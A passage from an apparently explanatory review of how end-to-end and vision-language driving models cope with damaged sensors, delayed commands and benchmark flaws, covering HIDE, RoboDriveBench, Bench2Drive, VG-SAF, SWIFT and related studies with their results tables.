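| Fog | 20.2% | 42 | 14 |
| Rain | 16.6% | 30 | 27 |

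The last two columns show why Guo and Song compared each scene with itself. When dirt covered the obstacle, the outcome changed in 45 scenes, with a split of 39 to 6. If the dirt had no effect, the split should be about even, and one this uneven would be extremely unlikely. When the dirt was elsewhere, the split was 19 to 14, which could easily be chance. So AutoVLA uses the image of the obstacle, and losing it matters more than losing a similar area of background.

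The evidence is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest, because the scenes are not independent. They come from only 80 drives, and labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so a car that waits behind a bus for ten seconds can supply up to 20 nearly identical scenes.

### What kind of collisions these are

AutoVLA's collision rate is high even with clean images, at 16.1%. Guo and Song's breakdown by speed puts about 92 of the 111 collisions in the 247 scenes where the ego vehicle was standing still, so in most cases AutoVLA planned to set off while the human driver stayed put. This doesn't fit well with their explanation that the planner carries on at its current speed and reaches a car that the human driver stopped behind.

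About 20 of the 33 additional collisions that dirt over the obstacle caused happened in the same scenes. A car that pulls away from a standstill toward a stationary car is moving slowly and has time to correct its plan. The first contact in the clean runs typically came 4.5 seconds into the plan, and a real car would replan many times before then. Within the first three seconds, the clean collision rate was 0.6%, and dirt over the obstacle raised it by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Strong glare raised it by 1.2 points, which was significant but amounts to about eight scenes.

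HIDE is an open-loop test, so it can't show whether later frames would have let the car recover. Those frames might not have helped if the dirt stayed on the lens. But the obstacle would move in the image as the car approached, and could emerge from behind the smear.

### Speeding up, slowing down

A careful driver who suddenly can't see part of the road slows down. Guo and Song tested whether the models do the same. The table gives the change in collision rate, in percentage points, and the change in the length of the planned path:

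| Model | Clean collision rate | Dirt over the obstacle | Dirt elsewhere | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 16.1% | +4.8, +0.64 m | +0.7, −0.03 m | +4.1, +0.07 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 2.4% | +0.6, −1.10 m | −0.1, +0.02 m | +8.7, +0.23 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0% | 0, +0.62 m | 0, +0.42 m | 0, +0.63 m |

AutoVLA planned to drive farther when dirt covered the obstacle. Of the 39 plans that collided only because of the dirt, 36 were longer than the corresponding plan without dirt. The network apparently treated the smear as open road. Qwen-Drive planned to drive about a metre less, which is safer.

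Impromptu-VLA is harder to judge because it plans only three seconds ahead, too short for the collisions that the other two models produced, and because Guo and Song could run it on only 134 scenes. Its paths grew longer whether the dirt covered the obstacle or the background, but only 17 centimetres more when it covered the obstacle.

On 1,004 real night scenes, Qwen-Drive planned to travel an average of 0.51 metres less when dirt covered the obstacle than when the dirt was elsewhere, but its collision rate was 9 percentage points higher. A planner can slow down in most scenes and still hit something in a few. Moderate glare away from the obstacle also raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 2.8 percentage points, an exception to the general claim that damage away from the obstacle leaves the plan unchanged.

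The fog result needs the most caution. Fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in the main experiment, the largest effect in that experiment. But in a later set of 599 scenes from day, night and rain recordings, its collision rate was 5.2% both with and without fog, and AutoVLA's rose by only one point.

Damage to the latest frame alone barely changed AutoVLA's collision rate, because the three earlier frames still showed the obstacle. But sudden strong glare lengthened the planned path by 0.87 metres on average, about as much as lasting glare did, and raised the share of plans that came within 2 metres of the obstacle from 10.9% to 14.4%. The collision rate may therefore understate the danger of a brief flash.

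### Reusing the last clean frame

Since a few clean frames offer so much protection, Guo and Song tried giving an old one back to the model. Their method, temporal reference fill (TRF), needs no training and leaves the planner as it is. For each camera it works as follows:

1. It keeps the last frame that it considers clean.
2. It divides each new frame into small blocks and compares them with that reference. It flags a block if most of its pixels have newly turned white, or if it has lost most of its visible texture.
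3. If the flagged area is a quarter of the image or less, TRF fills it with the matching part of the reference.
4. If the area is larger, TRF passes the whole reference frame to the planner.

On 600 scenes, this cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0% with dirt over the obstacle and from 20.8% to 16.0% with strong glare, close to the clean rate of 16.3%. On real night scenes with added dirt, the collision rate fell from 22.9% to 19.2% for AutoVLA and from 13.9% to 7.0% for Qwen-Drive.

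Methods that used only the current frame did worse because, when dirt completely covers a pedestrian, the frame contains no trace of that person. Software that paints over the smear can only fill in a plausible background. With this kind of repair, AutoVLA's collision rate in the later set of scenes was 27.3%, compared with 25.6% without repair. A revised version of TRF, which always uses the old frame without realigning it and switches to a haze-removal method for fog, lowered the rate to 21.5%.

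TRF can be dangerous because it relies on an old image, as a frozen camera would. In the tests, the reference image was two seconds old. The median speed in the original 691 scenes was 1.9 metres per second, so the car had typically moved less than 4 metres and the old image was still nearly right. At 15 metres per second, the car would have moved 30 metres, and a stationary van 20 metres away would appear to be 50 metres away. A child who had stepped into the road in the last two seconds would not appear at all.

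In live use the reference could be even older, because TRF updates it only after a frame with nothing flagged, and it wrongly flagged more than 2% of the image in 60% of clean frames. The repair looks useful for a slow car in a queue, but at high speed it might be safer to use the same detector to alert the planner to the loss of visibility, so that the car slows down.

### Whether language-based models resist corruption better

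Vision-language models learn from a much broader range of images than a driving dataset contains, which might help them cope with snow or darkness. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called RoboDriveBench, which applies six kinds of degradation to nuScenes recordings: darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. The comparison included UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models without a language component, and two language-based planners that the group rebuilt on a shared network.

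The language-based models were more robust in most of the sensor tests, though Liao and colleagues still consider their robustness inadequate. One reason for doubt is how the benchmark measures robustness. A language model sometimes outputs text that isn't a valid path, and the usual scores leave those cases out. The group therefore multiplies two factors:

score = (average path error with damage / average path error without) × (1 + share of invalid outputs)

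A lower score is better. If the damage raises the error from 0.5 to 0.6 metres and 5% of outputs are invalid, the score is 1.2 × 1.05 = 1.26. But using a ratio favours models that already had large errors. With no invalid outputs, a planner whose error rises from 0.4 to 0.8 metres scores 2.0, while one whose error rises from 1.0 to 1.2 metres scores 1.2, even though the second planner's paths are worse both with and without the damage.

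A model that ignored its cameras would get a perfect robustness score of 1. This matters in practice because the path error on nuScenes depends mostly on the car's own motion, and the rebuilt DriveVLM receives the car's last two seconds of movement as input. A higher score could therefore mean that a model has better vision or that it relies less on its cameras. Placing the damage over an obstacle, as HIDE does, would help distinguish between these explanations.

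Language-based planners also take a text prompt, which other planners lack. RoboDriveBench corrupts this prompt in five ways, including scrambled characters, missing words, conversation between passengers, and spoken commands that conflict with the traffic. Liao and colleagues found the models significantly vulnerable to these corruptions. A catalogue of sensor faults, like the one by Possenti and colleagues, would not cover them.

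### The driving score

All these tests are open-loop. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score well in open-loop tests but do not drive well in closed loop. The standard closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models is now *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has 220 short CARLA routes, each built around one difficult situation.

Its main measure is CARLA's driving score. For each route,

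driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1, and each collision or traffic violation multiplies it by a penalty factor. Suppose the factors are 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that does each once and covers 90% of the route gets a combined score of 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8. A car that drives 37.8% of the route without infractions and then stops for good gets the same score, although it is much less dangerous. Measuring how a sensor fault affects safety therefore requires both parts of the score.

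Zhang, Jin and colleagues extended the benchmark in 2026 with Bench2Drive-Robust. According to Guo and Song, it tests closed-loop driving with failing camera streams, errors in the car's measured motion, and control delay. Including motion errors is valuable because, if planners rely on the car's speed as heavily as the open-loop results suggest, a wrong speed reading could do more harm than a dirty lens.

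### TransFuser with a damaged camera or lidar

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, measured TransFuser's driving score with a damaged camera, a damaged lidar or both. They used Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres. For each route, they picked one type of damage per sensor at random, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, and applied it to every frame.

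| Agent | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Lidar only | n/a | 16.8 | n/a |
| Both sensors, fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The main comparison has no runs with both sensors intact, so it doesn't show how many points TransFuser lost because of the damage. It does show that a second sensor doesn't guarantee safety, since the agent that gave both sensors equal weight did no better with a damaged camera and a working lidar than the agent that had only the damaged camera.

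Tao and colleagues conclude that TransFuser relies more on its camera than on its lidar. TransFuser's scores varied by about seven points between the three runs, so the 4.3-point difference may be due to chance.

With both sensors damaged, TransFuser still completed 77% of the route on average, but its infraction score was 0.34. Its low driving score came mostly from collisions and violations rather than from stopping. AutoVLA similarly planned to keep driving when dirt hid the obstacle.

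VG-SAF, the group's own method, adds a network output that estimates how unreliable each part of each sensor's data is, and gives the unreliable parts less weight before the model plans a path. A second step shifts weight from the worse sensor to the better one, but keeps each sensor's weight at 15% or more. The group trained the estimates by deliberately damaging the input and using a map of the damage as the correct answer.

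VG-SAF scored 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser in every condition. It was trained on the same 13 types of damage used in the test, though on different routes, so its advantage might be smaller for a fault that was not simulated. It also responds weakly to colour shifts, which raised the camera's estimated unreliability by only about 10%, while motion blur raised it 29-fold. Colour matters at traffic lights, which Apollo misread in FADE's tinted images.

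### Late commands

A slow computer can be as harmful as a damaged sensor, but standard closed-loop tests hide this because CARLA pauses the traffic while the driving model computes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, removed this pause. In their test on Bench2Drive, traffic kept moving under the old commands until the new ones arrived:

| Delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
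|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

With a one-second delay, the car succeeded on about two of the 220 routes. SWIFT takes about 110 milliseconds per decision, so its realistic score is close to 75.6. It reaches this speed by splitting the work between two networks. A large network runs on its own processor and updates its predictions of how the scene will develop once a second. A small network combines those predictions with the newest images ten times a second.

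Other published models in the group's comparison take 604 to 2,500 milliseconds per decision. The slowest has a driving score of 79.3, but that score is a poor guide to how it would drive in real time on the same hardware. However, Wang and colleagues injected delay only into SWIFT, and a model trained with delayed commands might handle the delay better.

Old images harmed driving much less than late commands did. When the group withheld the newest images, so SWIFT planned from camera data at least one second old, its driving score fell by 10.8 points. It still received its current speed and directions, and its large network had learned to predict two seconds ahead. The average score again understates the effect in dangerous situations, as the success rate fell from 88% to 62% when emergency braking was required.

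### A car that scores 48.6 without sensors

These comparisons assume that the driving score measures the model's own driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is sometimes false on Bench2Drive.

Bench2Drive's default controller turns a model's path into steering by calculating one angle toward that path and another toward a target point on the correct route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car has strayed too far. This rule was meant to reduce noise on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

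Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the override off for two models on a ten-route subset:

| Driver | Score with the override | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Constant 5 m/s toward the target point, no sensors | 48.6 | n/a |

A car that ignored all its sensors scored within five points of two well-known models. Most of UniAD's score came from the controller. The test used only ten routes, so UniAD's 30% success rate with the override represents just three routes, but the fall of more than 33 points is hard to dismiss.

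The controller's override can distort the results of tests with degraded sensors. If a tester blanks the camera and the controller keeps the car on the road, the model looks more robust than it is. If the model swerves around an obstacle but the controller replaces the sharp turn with a shallow one, the test counts the crash as the model's failure. Testing the car without sensors as a baseline would reveal the first problem.

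The criticism applies to some results more than others. Of the eight models Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller. Tao and colleagues used different routes, so this flaw doesn't affect their TransFuser scores. But their agents also receive a target point, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models learned to steer toward the point as a shortcut. That may help explain how TransFuser covered 77% of its routes with both sensors damaged.

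The group found a second mismatch in the target points, which were typically about 5 metres ahead in the training data but 65 metres ahead when UniAD drove the test routes. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. An unfamiliar navigation signal can therefore lower a model's score even when its cameras work perfectly.

Bench2Drive's comfort score is even less suitable for testing degraded sensors. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still, so a fault that made the car stop permanently would improve it.

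### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network's weights during use, without labels, to help it handle damaged input. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this with severe image noise on the same ten-route subset. The driving score rose for all five models. When the researchers tested several settings, they reported the one with the highest score after adaptation, so the reported gains are larger than a developer could expect from settings chosen in advance. In open-loop tests, performance got worse in some scenarios. The method also has no rule yet for when to start and stop adapting.

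Liao and colleagues use a different signal, the model's own confidence. Their model plans one path from the camera, one from the lidar and one from all its sensors together, then trains on the most probable path as if it were correct. This works only if the network's confidence falls when a sensor fails. A network may be confident even when it mistakes a smear of dirt for open road, and the training would then spread that error to the paths planned from other inputs. The group also ran the adaptation on 32 examples before the test rather than during a drive.

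### Unusual scenes with working sensors

*Fail2Drive* (2026) puts end-to-end models in unfamiliar conditions by changing the scenes while leaving the sensors intact. It is a CARLA benchmark of rare situations, designed to show whether a model has learned to drive or only memorized the standard test routes.

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that a driving model called AutoMoT, tested on routes held out from development, scored 97.6 on one version of Bench2Drive, 87.2 on the next version and 79.5 on Fail2Drive. Comparing a clean score from one paper with a corrupted score from another can therefore mislead, because a ten-point difference like the one between the two Bench2Drive versions might have nothing to do with the sensors.

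ROSE-Drive wraps an unchanged driving model in software that uses current observations to choose what the car should do next. It raised AutoMoT's score on the held-out Fail2Drive routes to 91.8. The system was extended specifically for Fail2Drive's conditions, so the gain may not carry over to other rare situations.

*AutoAgent0* takes a similar approach, using a separate detector, with added modules for pedestrians and static obstacles, to supervise an unchanged driving model. This restores the explicit perception output that end-to-end models had removed, which testers can compare with ground truth. *AutoAgent0* also uses a large general-purpose model, Opus 5, to interpret the scene and choose a recovery. Given SWIFT's results with delayed commands, that model's response time deserves a separate test.
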